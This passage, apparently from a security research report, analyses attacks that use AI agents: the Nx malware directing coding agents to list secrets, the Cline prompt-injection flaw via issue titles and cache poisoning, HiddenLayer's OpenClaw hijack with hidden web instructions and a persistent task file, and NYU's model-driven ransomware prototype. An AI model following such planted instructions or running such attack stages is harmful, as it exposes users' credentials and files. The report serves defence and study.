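Wiz counted more than 20,000 files leaked through the agents' lists and found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in them. Most of these secrets were keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Although the first set of instructions targeted cryptocurrency wallets, Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

Wiz counted over 2,000 unique verified secrets leaked in the attack as a whole, and GitGuardian counted 2,349, about half of which were still valid when it checked. By either count, the agents accounted for less than a tenth of the usable secrets. A few lines of ordinary code collected the rest by looking in places where developers are known to keep tokens.

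A script could have done the agents' part too. The first set of instructions already specified which folders to search and which file names to look for, and turning that list into a search command is routine. McCarty's tests do show one advantage of an agent. Gemini's first search command failed because it used options that macOS does not support, and the model responded to the error by writing one that worked. But an attacker who tested a script on a Mac beforehand would have found and fixed the same problem, and the script would then have run on every infected machine, with or without an AI tool.

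Wiz suggests that the attacker gained flexibility and novelty, which might help malware get past detection, but lost consistency. It is hard to see how the approach helped the malware evade detection in this case, because the instructions were in the package in plain text, and Gooding and colleagues report that their company's scanner flagged the malicious versions shortly after publication.

The attack is a poor test of what a deployed agent could contribute, however, because the attacker made so little use of one. An agent might read a configuration file, recognise which entries matter and follow them to another system. These agents only had to list files, and the later instructions asked for broad categories such as text and configuration files. Claude listed 181,071 files in one of McCarty's runs and 89 in others, though not always the same ones. The fixed code would have tried to read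 everything on either list, so the attack made no use of any judgement the model had about which files were valuable.

The Nx attack matters as a precedent. Kurmi describes it as "the first known case" of attackers using developers' AI assistants this way in a supply-chain attack and, elsewhere in the same article, as one of the first. In the earlier attempt through Amazon Q, no agent started work. The agents launched in the Nx attack ran on victims' machines, finished the task in at least some cases and exposed real credentials, which is much better evidence that this technique has worked outside a laboratory.

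### From a stolen token to a cloud administrator

The worst damage came afterwards, from the stolen GitHub tokens. Almost 90% of them still worked on the morning of 28 August, a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them. That afternoon someone began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz attributes this to a simple Python script that handled one repository at a time. It counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and over 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

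Many employers did not know the attack had affected them. The malware had often left its traces in developers' personal GitHub accounts, outside their employers' logs. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, the vast majority said they had seen no earlier sign of it.

One intrusion shows how far a single token could lead. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. Google attributes the intrusion to a group it tracks as UNC6426, and the original poisoning of Nx to a separate, unknown group. It gives the sequence in days from the first infection, to protect the victim's identity:

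- **First day.** An employee opens a code editor that has the Nx Console extension. QUIETVAULT runs, steals the developer's GitHub token and uploads it to a public repository. Later that day the unknown group uses the token to enter the company's GitHub environment.
- **Two days later.** UNC6426 begins searching that environment with Nord Stream, a tool for extracting secrets from automated build systems, and obtains the credentials of a service account.
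- **Three days later.** UNC6426 uses the service account to exploit a trusted link between GitHub and the company's AWS cloud. The link gives it a role meant for deploying software, which has enough permissions to create another role with full administrator rights.

The intruders then read files in the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made its internal code repositories public. The company detected them three days after the first infection and removed their access.

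Google does not explain how UNC6426 got the token. The first group might have helped, but UNC6426 did not need help, because the token had been in a public repository where anyone could copy it.

Google's detailed account does not show that an AI agent got the attackers into the cloud, though its summary could easily give that impression. The summary says that attackers used language models "to automate credential harvesting" and moved from a developer's machine to full control of the cloud. According to the detailed account, QUIETVAULT used the AI tool on the employee's machine to "attempt" a search, but Google does not report that the search found anything. The attackers reached the cloud using a GitHub token, which the malware's fixed code was written to take from any machine that had one, whether or not an AI tool was installed. From there, UNC6426 relied on an existing hacking tool and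 a deployment role with far too many permissions.

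## The Cline release, February 2026, and how deployment differs from prompt injection

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program also received OpenClaw, a different AI agent. The Nx malware had looked for agents already on a developer's machine, whereas this release installed a new one. As far as anyone has reported, the release never gave OpenClaw a task.

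Researchers suspect that the attacker got the token by hijacking another agent, which Cline used to sort bug reports. If so, the incident involved both a hijacking and something close to a deployment.

### An agent that strangers could instruct

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the weakness to a GitHub workflow that the company added on 21 December 2025. Any GitHub user could open an issue (a bug report or request) in Cline's public repository, and the workflow started Claude to analyse and respond to each one. Claude could run shell commands, and no human reviewed them as they ran.

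The workflow was open to prompt injection because it copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, next to Cline's own instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and nothing in that format forces it to treat one part as orders and another as data. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in a tool's output, such as a web page the agent fetched. That training probably helped less here, because the title was part of the request.

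The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tested it on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt.

The Nx break-in had begun with an older form of the same mistake, in which titles went straight into a shell command. Cline's workflow put titles into the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands, which Cline now calls "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

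The sorting agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not publish releases. The only secret it could reach directly was the key for Anthropic's service. But its workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable build files, with the job that built Cline's nightly test releases, and that job held the publishing tokens. An attacker who could run code in the sorting workflow could plant altered files in the cache and take the tokens once the nightly job loaded those files. The npm token from the nightly job also worked for ordinary releases, because Cline published both under the same package name.

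### How firmly the evidence ties the token to prompt injection

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried three more times over the next five weeks to get an answer. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

By then somebody had probably already broken in. Several nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February had failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of a cache-tampering tool Khan had released publicly. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed the claim on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token. However, it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The company had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that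 page did not list the exposed token.

Cline identified the token and revoked it afterwards, so it is well established that the attacker used it to publish the release. The failed builds make it likely that someone had tampered with the cache. The evidence for prompt injection is weaker, because nobody has published an issue title containing the injected text or a log of the agent following it. Khan considers the sorting workflow "the most obvious path" but writes that it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" do through the workflow but does not say that anyone did.

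Some later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor "exploited the same flaw". The Hacker News (2026) outlines Khan's chain of steps and adds that "this is exactly what happened". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) stays closer to the evidence, noting that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token.

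Prompt injection is still the best explanation. The flaw was open at the right time, exploiting it required only a GitHub account, and it led to the token that the attacker used. Cline could probably confirm or rule this out by publishing the sorting agent's logs, if it still has them.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC. According to OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the release added one instruction, which made npm install the latest version of OpenClaw on the same machine. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked the attacker's version as deprecated seven minutes later. The advisory rates the incident low severity. The incident did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which had over five million installs.

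*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, the figure most accounts repeat. LWN's news item *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which takes its headline from a blog post, counts these downloads as compromised machines. That overstates the damage, because build servers and security scanners also download packages. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of Cline over 30 days, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the attacker seems to have reached roughly the package's normal traffic. Some real installations did follow. Microsoft's threat intelligence team, quoted by The Hacker News, saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

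StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's analysis, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The release came from an ordinary user account, whereas earlier ones came from Cline's automated build system and carried a signed record of origin. It lacked that record, as had the malicious Nx packages. Plate points out that Cline had set up the safer method of publishing but had apparently never switched off the old one, so a stolen token was still enough to publish a release.

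### Was it a deployment?

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's machine, where it can execute commands, control a browser and take requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. A background service called the Gateway keeps it available.

Likhith calls OpenClaw an "exceptionally high-value implant" because the Gateway survives reboots, accepts commands and can read credentials. This describes what OpenClaw can do after someone has set it up. Plate found that the instruction added to the Cline release only installed the package and neither installed nor started the Gateway, which makes Plate's account the relevant one for judging this incident.

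OpenClaw also does nothing until somebody gives it keys for a model service, as a reader called nickodell pointed out in the comments on LWN's item. No published analysis reports that the release supplied any. Anonymous comments are normally weak evidence, but this one follows from how agents work, because an agent can't run its loop without a model to query. The same reader noted that the serious OpenClaw vulnerability in Likhith's account affected older versions, whereas the attacker's instruction fetched the newest.

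The release can be checked against each part of MITRE's definition of "Deploy AI Agent", with one row added for the model, which the definition takes for granted:

| Element | In the Cline release |
|---|---|
| Attacker's code runs in the victim's environment | Present: npm carried out the added instruction during installation |
| Agent with access to powerful tools | Installed but idle |
| Attacker launches the agent | Missing, by Plate's analysis |
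| Agent has a model it can query | None supplied, as far as anyone has reported |
| Attacker sets a system prompt or goal | Missing |
| Attacker turns off user interaction | Missing, though OpenClaw's default settings asked for little approval anyway |
| Agent acts on the attacker's behalf | No reported case |

The attacker delivered an agent but did not deploy it. MITRE has not classified the incident in ATLAS, because none of the 20 case studies it added between February and July 2026 covers Cline.

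Nobody knows why the attacker chose this payload. An ordinary credential stealer could have been delivered the same way and would have done far more harm. Plate thinks the attack has "more the character of a prank", and SafeDep reads it as a proof of concept. LWN's readers suggested a joke, an attempt to inflate OpenClaw's installation numbers, or a scare story by someone with a product to sell. All of these explanations fit a harmless payload, and no evidence favors one over the others.

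Snyk quotes a more worrying interpretation from the security researcher Yuval Zacharia: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Zacharia's condition is that the attacker can send the agent prompts remotely, and version 2.3.0 opened no channel for that. To use the idle copies, the attacker would have needed another way to run code on each machine, a model key and a goal. Anyone who had those could also install OpenClaw, so finding it already installed would save them very little.

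The companies also disagree about whether affected users should replace their passwords and keys. Plate says they don't need to. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, advises replacing any that were accessible on the machine. Plate's advice fits the known contents of the release, but Snyk's is a reasonable precaution for anyone who can't tell whether something else started OpenClaw afterwards.

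### Hijacked and deployed agents compared

The agent that sorted Cline's issues and the copies of OpenClaw on users' machines posed different problems. The table sets out the general contrast, using a deployed agent that the attacker has actually started:

| | Hijacked agent | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who launches it? | The victim, for the victim's purposes | The attacker |
| Whose instructions rank highest? | The victim's, which the attacker's text must override or blend into | The attacker's |
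| Must the attacker already be able to run code there? | No, they only need to place text where the agent will read it | Yes |
| Whose permissions apply? | Those the victim gave the agent | Those of the account under which the attacker's code runs |
| What might the victim notice? | Odd behaviour in a session or workflow they know about | An unfamiliar process, package or bill |
| Which defences work? | Screening untrusted text, granting fewer tools, asking before risky actions | Keeping out untrusted code, restricting accounts, controlling which agents can start and which models they can reach |

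The most important difference is that an attacker must already be able to run code on a machine to deploy an agent there, while prompt injection can give them that ability. Hijacking one agent can therefore lead to the deployment of another, and defenders who find a deployed agent should ask whether the attacker got in this way.

It can be hard to tell who launched an agent. A stranger could start Cline's sorting agent by opening an issue, but the agent still counts as hijacked rather than deployed by the attacker, because Cline had written the workflow, given the agent its purpose and chosen its tools.

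Permissions matter whether an attacker hijacks the victim's agent or deploys their own, but the victim has more control over the permissions of a hijacked agent. Cline had limited what its sorting agent could do on GitHub, so an intruder had to use the cache that the agent's workflow shared with the publishing workflow to reach the publishing tokens. Without that shared cache, the known route to the tokens would not have worked.

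Even an agent with few tools can leak secrets. Khan advised Cline to restrict the sorting agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands, but a later Microsoft experiment, which MITRE catalogues as AML.CS0067, shows that reading files can be dangerous too. Microsoft's researchers planted instructions in GitHub content for Claude to process through the same Anthropic software that Cline had used. The agent read an API key from its own process's settings and disclosed it. Its shell commands ran in a sandbox without access to the key, but its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. Anthropic blocked this route in May 2026. An agent that strangers can send text to should preferably have no access to secrets, whatever tools it has.

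The victim's chances of noticing also differ. A hijacked agent leaves traces in records the victim already keeps, such as the conversation on screen, the list of issues or the workflow's logs. When an attacker deploys an agent, the machine's owner never opened a session and has no conversation to review. They may instead find an unexpected program, unexplained charges for model use or connections to a model service from a machine that should not make them.

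### Why filtering cannot stop an attacker who writes the system prompt

Many defences against prompt injection operate at the point where the harness has fetched a web page, an email or an issue but hasn't yet added the text to the prompt. The harness may run a classifier that looks for hidden instructions. It may also put markers around the text to tell the model that everything between them is data, a method called spotlighting. Both defences are designed for cases where the agent's operator is trustworthy and the danger comes from outside.

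An attacker who launches the agent is its operator and supplies the goal in the system prompt or the first request. A prompt injection filter inspects outside content, so it would not check either one. Scanning the system prompt for instructions would not help, because system prompts are supposed to contain instructions. A perfect filter might even help the attacker by stopping text on the victim's machine from distracting the agent from its task.

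Training models to prefer the operator's instructions has the same limitation. Here the attacker writes the system prompt, so a model that reliably ranks that prompt above the text it reads will put the attacker's goal first. Refusals and monitoring by the model's provider can still help, because both depend partly on the content of the request.

Some protections work in both cases. In LWN's discussion, a reader called excors argued that the model by itself does nothing harmful, and that the risk comes from the harness, the surrounding program that turns the model's untrustworthy output into sensitive actions. On this view, defenders should remove dangerous capabilities from the harness. That works well for an agent the victim configures. But an attacker who deploys an agent can change or replace its harness, so defenders have to impose the limits from outside, through the account, the operating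 system or the network.

### HiddenLayer's demonstration: a hijacked OpenClaw

Two weeks before the Cline release, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could control a copy of OpenClaw that the victim had installed and was using. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, describe the demonstration, which ATLAS lists as AML.CS0051. It went roughly as follows:

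1. The researchers put hidden instructions on a web page. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise the page.
2. The hidden text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to label the model's own reasoning. The model treated it as genuine and ran a command that fetched the researchers' script. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval.
3. The script added lines to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw copies this file into the system prompt of every new session and, by default, tells the model every 30 minutes to carry out any tasks listed there.
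4. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for new tasks and performed them. One task sent the researchers the user's stored keys for model services and messaging apps.

OpenClaw used spotlighting only for some kinds of outside content, and its filter was too narrow to catch the imitation markers. McCauley and colleagues blame the design more than the filter. OpenClaw let the model decide whether to run a command or open a file, and it ran commands in a sandbox only if the user turned one on. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, ran the attack against its own test installation. The work shows that the method was possible with OpenClaw as it stood in early February, but not that criminals were using it.

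This attack was a hijacking throughout. The user had installed OpenClaw, started it, connected it to a model and asked it to read the page. The researchers needed no earlier access to the machine. Once their script ran, they could have launched their own agent, but the victim's agent was already doing what they wanted.

ATLAS lists this use of agents separately as AML.T0108, "AI Agent". The entry adds that attackers may keep control by altering the agent's configuration or memory, and may tell it not to report what it is doing. "Deploy AI Agent" covers starting an agent, whereas AML.T0108 covers sending orders through one.

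Both entries apply if an attacker launches an agent and then keeps sending it new tasks. The Amazon Q attack would have involved only deployment, since the attacker wrote one goal and left no way to send another. HiddenLayer's demonstration fits only AML.T0108.

In July 2026, MITRE rated AML.T0108 as "Demonstrated", one level below its rating for "Deploy AI Agent". The lower rating does not mean that hijacking agents is harder. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent* offers no more on countermeasures than the catalogue's page on deployment does.

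The idea is older than OpenClaw. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a later study of controlling agents through prompts, describes similar experiments from three years earlier, when ChatGPT first gained a browsing tool. Since then, many agents have gained the ability to run shell commands and stay active when nobody is using them.

AML.T0108 also differs from using an AI service as a relay, which ATLAS lists as AML.T0096. ATLAS cites SesameOp, a backdoor that passed commands through an OpenAI service. With a relay, the attacker hides messages in traffic to a trusted company, and no agent has to decide what to do with them.

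### Borderline cases

Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet, some with no login at all. O'Reilly could type requests into the chat window as if they came from the owner, and in at least one case this gave full control of the agent's container. MITRE lists the work as AML.CS0048. The owners had launched the agents, but O'Reilly's requests arrived as the user's own words rather than hidden in a web page or an email, so a filter for outside content would have missed them. Unlike an attacker who deploys an agent, one who uses an exposed panel needs no prior ability to run code. This is probably best treated as unauthorized use of the victim's agent, and the ordinary remedy is a working login and no exposure to the internet. A few days later, McCauley and colleagues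 counted more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways reachable from the internet, although most required authentication by default.

A later flaw in Cline's own software raises a similar problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) describes a task-board program, used by Cline's command-line tool, that accepted connections from any website the developer visited. A malicious site could send prompts to an agent that was already running. The advisory calls this hijacking, and it also counts as hijacking under the launch test. But the attacker's text would again carry the same authority as a user's request, so the useful fix is for the program to check which site is connecting.

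An attacker can also rewrite the configuration of an agent that the victim keeps running. HiddenLayer's researchers did this with OpenClaw's task file. The malicious npm packages that added hooks to Claude Code worked similarly, but the hooks ran fixed commands instead of instructing the model. In another OpenClaw demonstration, AML.CS0050, DepthFirst researchers used a malicious link to steal an access token. They then changed the agent's settings so that it ran commands outside its container and stopped asking for confirmation.

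These agents still count as hijacked because the victim launches them and keeps using them for real work, but in other respects they behave like deployed agents. The attacker's text may now be in the system prompt, confirmation may be off, and the agent may act unattended on a schedule. Filtering web pages could have prevented the first step of HiddenLayer's attack, but it would not block instructions that OpenClaw loads from its own files. An investigator should therefore record both who started the agent and who wrote its current instructions, since they may be different people.

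Defences against this kind of tampering are less developed. MITRE (2026) reviewed four OpenClaw cases shortly before the Cline release and listed countermeasures for most of the techniques, such as human approval and limits on tool use after an agent has read untrusted data. It marked the countermeasures for changes to an agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation". McCauley and colleagues propose that an agent should be unable to edit its own instructions, and that users should approve any change to them. The operating system would have to enforce that rule to stop McCauley and colleagues' own attack, because the script that altered OpenClaw's task file ran as an ordinary program with the user's permissions. A check inside OpenClaw's file-editing tool would not have caught it.

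## Ransomware 3.0: a laboratory test of an attack run by a language model

Ransomware is malware that locks or steals a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment. In August 2025, a team at New York University (NYU) tested whether a language model could carry out a whole ransomware attack without a human operator, from exploring the machine to writing the ransom note. The Amazon Q, Nx and Cline cases don't show whether this is possible, because no agent deployed in them is known to have done more than list files.

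In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can carry out every stage of an attack unaided, how well it decides which files matter and what to do with them, and what traces each stage leaves on the machine and the network.

### The test machines and models

The NYU team assumed that the attacker had already placed a program on the victim's machine, where it ran with an ordinary user's permissions and could reach a model over the network. The test did not cover breaking in, gaining higher privileges, spreading to other machines, evading security software or negotiating payment. Those are some of the hardest parts of a real campaign, so the results cover less than the phrase "ransomware lifecycle" suggests.

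The test used three types of machine: a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for an industrial controller. For each run, the team put 200 to 500 files on the machine, ten of them sensitive. The sensitive files included tax returns and exported passwords on the personal computer, cloud access keys and staff records on the server, and firmware and safety settings on the controller.

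The test used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The team chose open-weight models partly because a commercial provider would block the attack's requests and could suspend the account. The models ran on a separate server with two graphics processors, a setup that an attacker could copy with their own hardware.

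Raz and colleagues describe 30 runs, ten for each type of machine, but report results for each model separately. Nearly all the success rates are consistent with ten attempts per model on each type of machine, so both models were probably run on all 30 sets of files, for 60 attempts in total.

### A fixed order, with the details left to the model

A conventional program, which Raz and colleagues call the orchestrator, takes the model through four stages:

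1. **Reconnaissance.** The model gathers basic facts about the machine and lists the user's files.
2. **Leverage.** It picks out the files that look sensitive and tries to read them.
3. **Launch.** It chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and the attack goes ahead.
4. **Notify.** It writes a ransom note based on what the earlier stages found.

For most of these tasks, the model writes a short piece of code. The orchestrator runs the code and returns the output to the model, which checks whether the code worked and corrects it if necessary. No published account of LAMEHUG, the malware that used a model to generate Windows commands, describes such feedback.

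The model has much less freedom than an agent such as Claude Code, which receives a goal and decides what to do next after each result. In Ransomware 3.0, the model cannot reorder the stages, add one or use a password it finds to log in to another machine, because the researchers had already made those decisions. Their claim that the model can "autonomously plan" the attack is therefore too strong, although the model did work out many of the details.

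They also helped with some of the details. The request for encryption code included an outline of the algorithm, and a conventional upload routine would run if the model's own code failed. Choosing an attack was not very demanding either, since there were three options for three types of machine. According to *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, an analysis by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, the program had already prompted the model to identify which of the three types it was on. The machines' names, such as "PC-JANE", gave further clues.

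### How often each stage worked

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each task succeeded, in the order personal computer, company server, controller.

| Stage | Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Describe the machine | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 90 |
| Reconnaissance | List the files | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Leverage | Pick out sensitive files | 100 / 90 / 100 | 70 / 70 / 70 |
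| Leverage | Read those files | 20 / 10 / 40 | 90 / 100 / 90 |
| Launch | Choose an attack | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Launch | Steal / encrypt / destroy | 70 / 90 / 100 | 50 / 80 / 90 |
| Notify | Write the note | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

If each model made ten attempts on each machine, the main attack worked in 48 of 60 attempts. In the text, Raz and colleagues give combined success rates of 65% for theft, 85% for encryption and 95% for destruction. The encryption and destruction rates match the averages of the two models' results, but the average for theft is 60%.

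Raz and colleagues write that success in picking out sensitive files meant finding all ten, yet the larger model scores 100% on the controller, where it found only 48% of them on average. The score must use a looser standard, perhaps that the model produced a usable list. Across all machines, the larger model found 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. Both did worst on the controller, probably because they chose files by name and location, and it is hard to tell from a configuration file's name that it keeps a machine running safely.

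The attack reached 96% of the files listed by the larger model and 90% of those listed by the smaller one. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the models correctly flagged "63 to 96 percent" of sensitive files, which seems to combine two different measures. The 96% is the share of files on the larger model's list that the attack reached, whether or not they were sensitive.

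The smaller model succeeded at encryption in eight runs, but its code followed the intended standard in only one of them. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could usually adapt the decryption program, but that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. Victims have less reason to pay a gang that has failed to restore earlier victims' files after payment.

### What the attacker gains from a fixed order

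The low scores for reading files come mainly from refusals, as the larger model often declined to help extract private data. In one run that the team examined closely, it refused to read the files but still helped to encrypt nine of the ten sensitive ones, because the orchestrator moved on to the next stage. The refusal only made the ransom note less personal. In the Nx attack, too, the code around the model kept running after a refusal.

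A fixed order of stages also makes costs easier to predict. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process), which Raz and colleagues calculated would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's rates. The attacker can test each stage beforehand and knows roughly what the program will attempt on a victim's machine, though not the exact code it will use.

The NYU team did not compare its design with a free-running agent. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Autonomous Adversary*, but with a different task, in which models had to move through a test network of Windows machines and read a protected file. In one mode the model followed an expert's list of steps, and in another it received only the objective.

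Given the expert's list of nine steps for the simpler of two scenarios, three of the five models completed them all. Without the list, results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, completing 16 of the 20 tasks it set itself, but it did not reach the protected file. It took 199 minutes, compared with 17 with the list, and used almost ten times as many tokens, about a fifth of them on one failed attempt to obtain an administrator's credentials. These results are from the best of several runs, so typical performance was presumably worse.

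The expert who wrote the list knew the network, which a real attacker may not. Even with this advantage, no model completed more than six of the ten steps in the harder scenario. Freedom to change the plan helped in at least one case. Claude Opus 4.5, working from a plan it had written itself, failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but found another way to the protected file.

A fixed order of stages suits ransomware on a single computer better than an intrusion into an unfamiliar network. Nearly every computer has files to list and copy, so the program can go through the same stages on each. In a network intrusion, whether a stolen password gives useful access depends on the victim, so a person or program has to decide what to try next.

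### What the prototype left behind

Raz and colleagues ran the attack with the larger model on a company server inside a sandbox to measure the traces it left. They recorded processor activity, disk activity, network traffic and system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. The program reached the encryption stage after about 75 seconds. They saw little processor or disk activity and none of the bulk reading and rewriting of files that often reveals ransomware.

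One recorded run is too little evidence for Raz and colleagues' conclusion that attacks of this kind may "proceed unnoticed". The program encrypted only nine files, and a conventional program that did the same would also be hard to notice. The team plotted only the 15 most common types of system call, so a small number of writes might not have appeared in the plot. The model did help by choosing a short list of files, but a script that searched for telling file names could have produced one too.

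Network traffic revealed more about the attack. It stayed below 30 kilobytes per second but rose and fell with the requests to the model. While the model refused to read the files, the program kept sending requests, which produced about twelve seconds of steady traffic. Anyone checking for connections to language models would notice them coming from a company server that had no reason to make them. Blocking those connections would have left the prototype without its attack code.

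Raz and colleagues also recommend monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoy files. Decoys seem particularly promising against this design, because the model looks for files whose names suggest valuable contents, and ordinary users have no reason to open a decoy. The order of the stages could also help defenders, since those who have studied one run know what is likely to come next.

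Researchers also disagree about whether antivirus programs can detect such malware by its signatures, the fixed patterns they look for. The model wrote different code in every run, and Raz and colleagues argue that this makes signatures ineffective. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET, said in a company interview that the program requesting the code stays the same and that security software can flag it. SentinelLABS adds that such malware has to carry its prompts and its means of reaching a model, and searched for both to find new samples. The search for keys to AI services found more than 7,000 files, almost all harmless, so the prompts were the more useful clue.

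Raz told CyberScoop that no major antivirus product detected the NYU program when it first appeared. But after analysing it, ESET could write a detection for the program itself, no matter how much the generated code varied.

### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

During final testing, the NYU team uploaded its program to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files and shares them with security researchers. The team did not clearly mark it as academic work. SentinelLABS dates the first samples to 25 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU’s Work* (2025) reports that Cherepanov found the program the next morning and that ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware" later that day. ESET named it PromptLock.

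ESET (2025) called PromptLock a proof of concept in its press release of 27 August and noted that the Bitcoin address in the ransom instructions reportedly belonged to Bitcoin's creator, which strongly suggests that nobody expected to collect a ransom. ESET put these caveats well below a headline that included the word "first".

Later coverage was even less cautious. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* said ESET had claimed to discover the malware "in the wild", meaning in real use, and iTnews reported that ESET had attributed it to malicious actors. CyberScoop also described the technique as prompt injection, although the researchers who built the prototype wrote its instructions themselves. Raz told CyberScoop that the coverage became widespread because the prototype was presented as "in the wild".

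According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET discovered the program's origin two days after the announcement. ESET (2025) published its correction on 3 September, about a week after the announcement. It acknowledged the NYU study but maintained that the samples were "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". In December, ESET was still using PromptLock as its example of AI-powered malware moving "from theory to reality". LAMEHUG and the Nx malware were better examples, since attackers had used both against real victims.

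Whether PromptLock was the first of anything depends on the wording:

- **The first malware to use generative AI.** Splunk's *Analytics Story*, part of a catalogue that defenders use to detect attacks, makes this claim. It is wrong, because CERT-UA had reported LAMEHUG the month before.
- **The first AI-powered ransomware.** SentinelLABS found an older program, MalTerminal, that could ask GPT-4 to write ransomware. It relied on an OpenAI interface that the company deprecated in November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.
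- **The first autonomous attack by a model in a laboratory.** Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Anthropic, had already had a model reproduce the 2017 Equifax data breach on a test network, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds LLMs Capable of Autonomous Cyberattack Execution* (2025) reported in July.
- **The first ransomware attack in which a model handled every stage in a closed loop.** This is roughly what Raz and colleagues claim for themselves, "to our knowledge". It may well be true of laboratory work, but it is much narrower than the headlines.

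SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* cites a real extortion campaign that Anthropic disclosed the same month. Criminals used Claude Code to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. As late as July 2026, ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) described JADEPUFFER as only "potentially" the first documented ransomware attack that a model had fully automated.

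A sample on VirusTotal shows that somebody had a copy of a program, not that anyone attacked a victim with it. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, rightly classes PromptLock as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm but had caused none. On MITRE's evidence scale, the NYU study alone would support only a rating of "Feasible".

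### What newer models can do

The NYU results cover two open-weight models from August 2025 and are now a poor guide to what an attacker's model could do. By May 2026, the strongest models could complete much longer attacks while choosing their own steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The network had no active defenders, so these results do not show how the models would perform against a company that was actively defending itself.

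Open-weight models, which are closer to what the NYU team used, have also improved. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones trailed the closed models by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Refusals and other safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests. The US standards agency NIST later reported that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed the same 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

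None of these tests repeated the NYU experiment or measured how well a model picks out sensitive files or writes a ransom note. But finding a way through a network of about 20 machines is much harder than working through four set stages on one, so a model that can do it would very probably manage those stages too, unless it refused.

A fixed order of stages is also less useful with a stronger model. Mamun and colleagues tested models from late 2025, which often lost their way without an expert's plan. Mythos Preview completed a longer attack without such a plan in more than half of its attempts. An attacker with a small, cheap model still has good reason to script the stages, while one with a stronger model can let it choose more of the sequence but will be less able to predict what it does.

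## The adaptive worm: a laboratory test of agents that copy themselves

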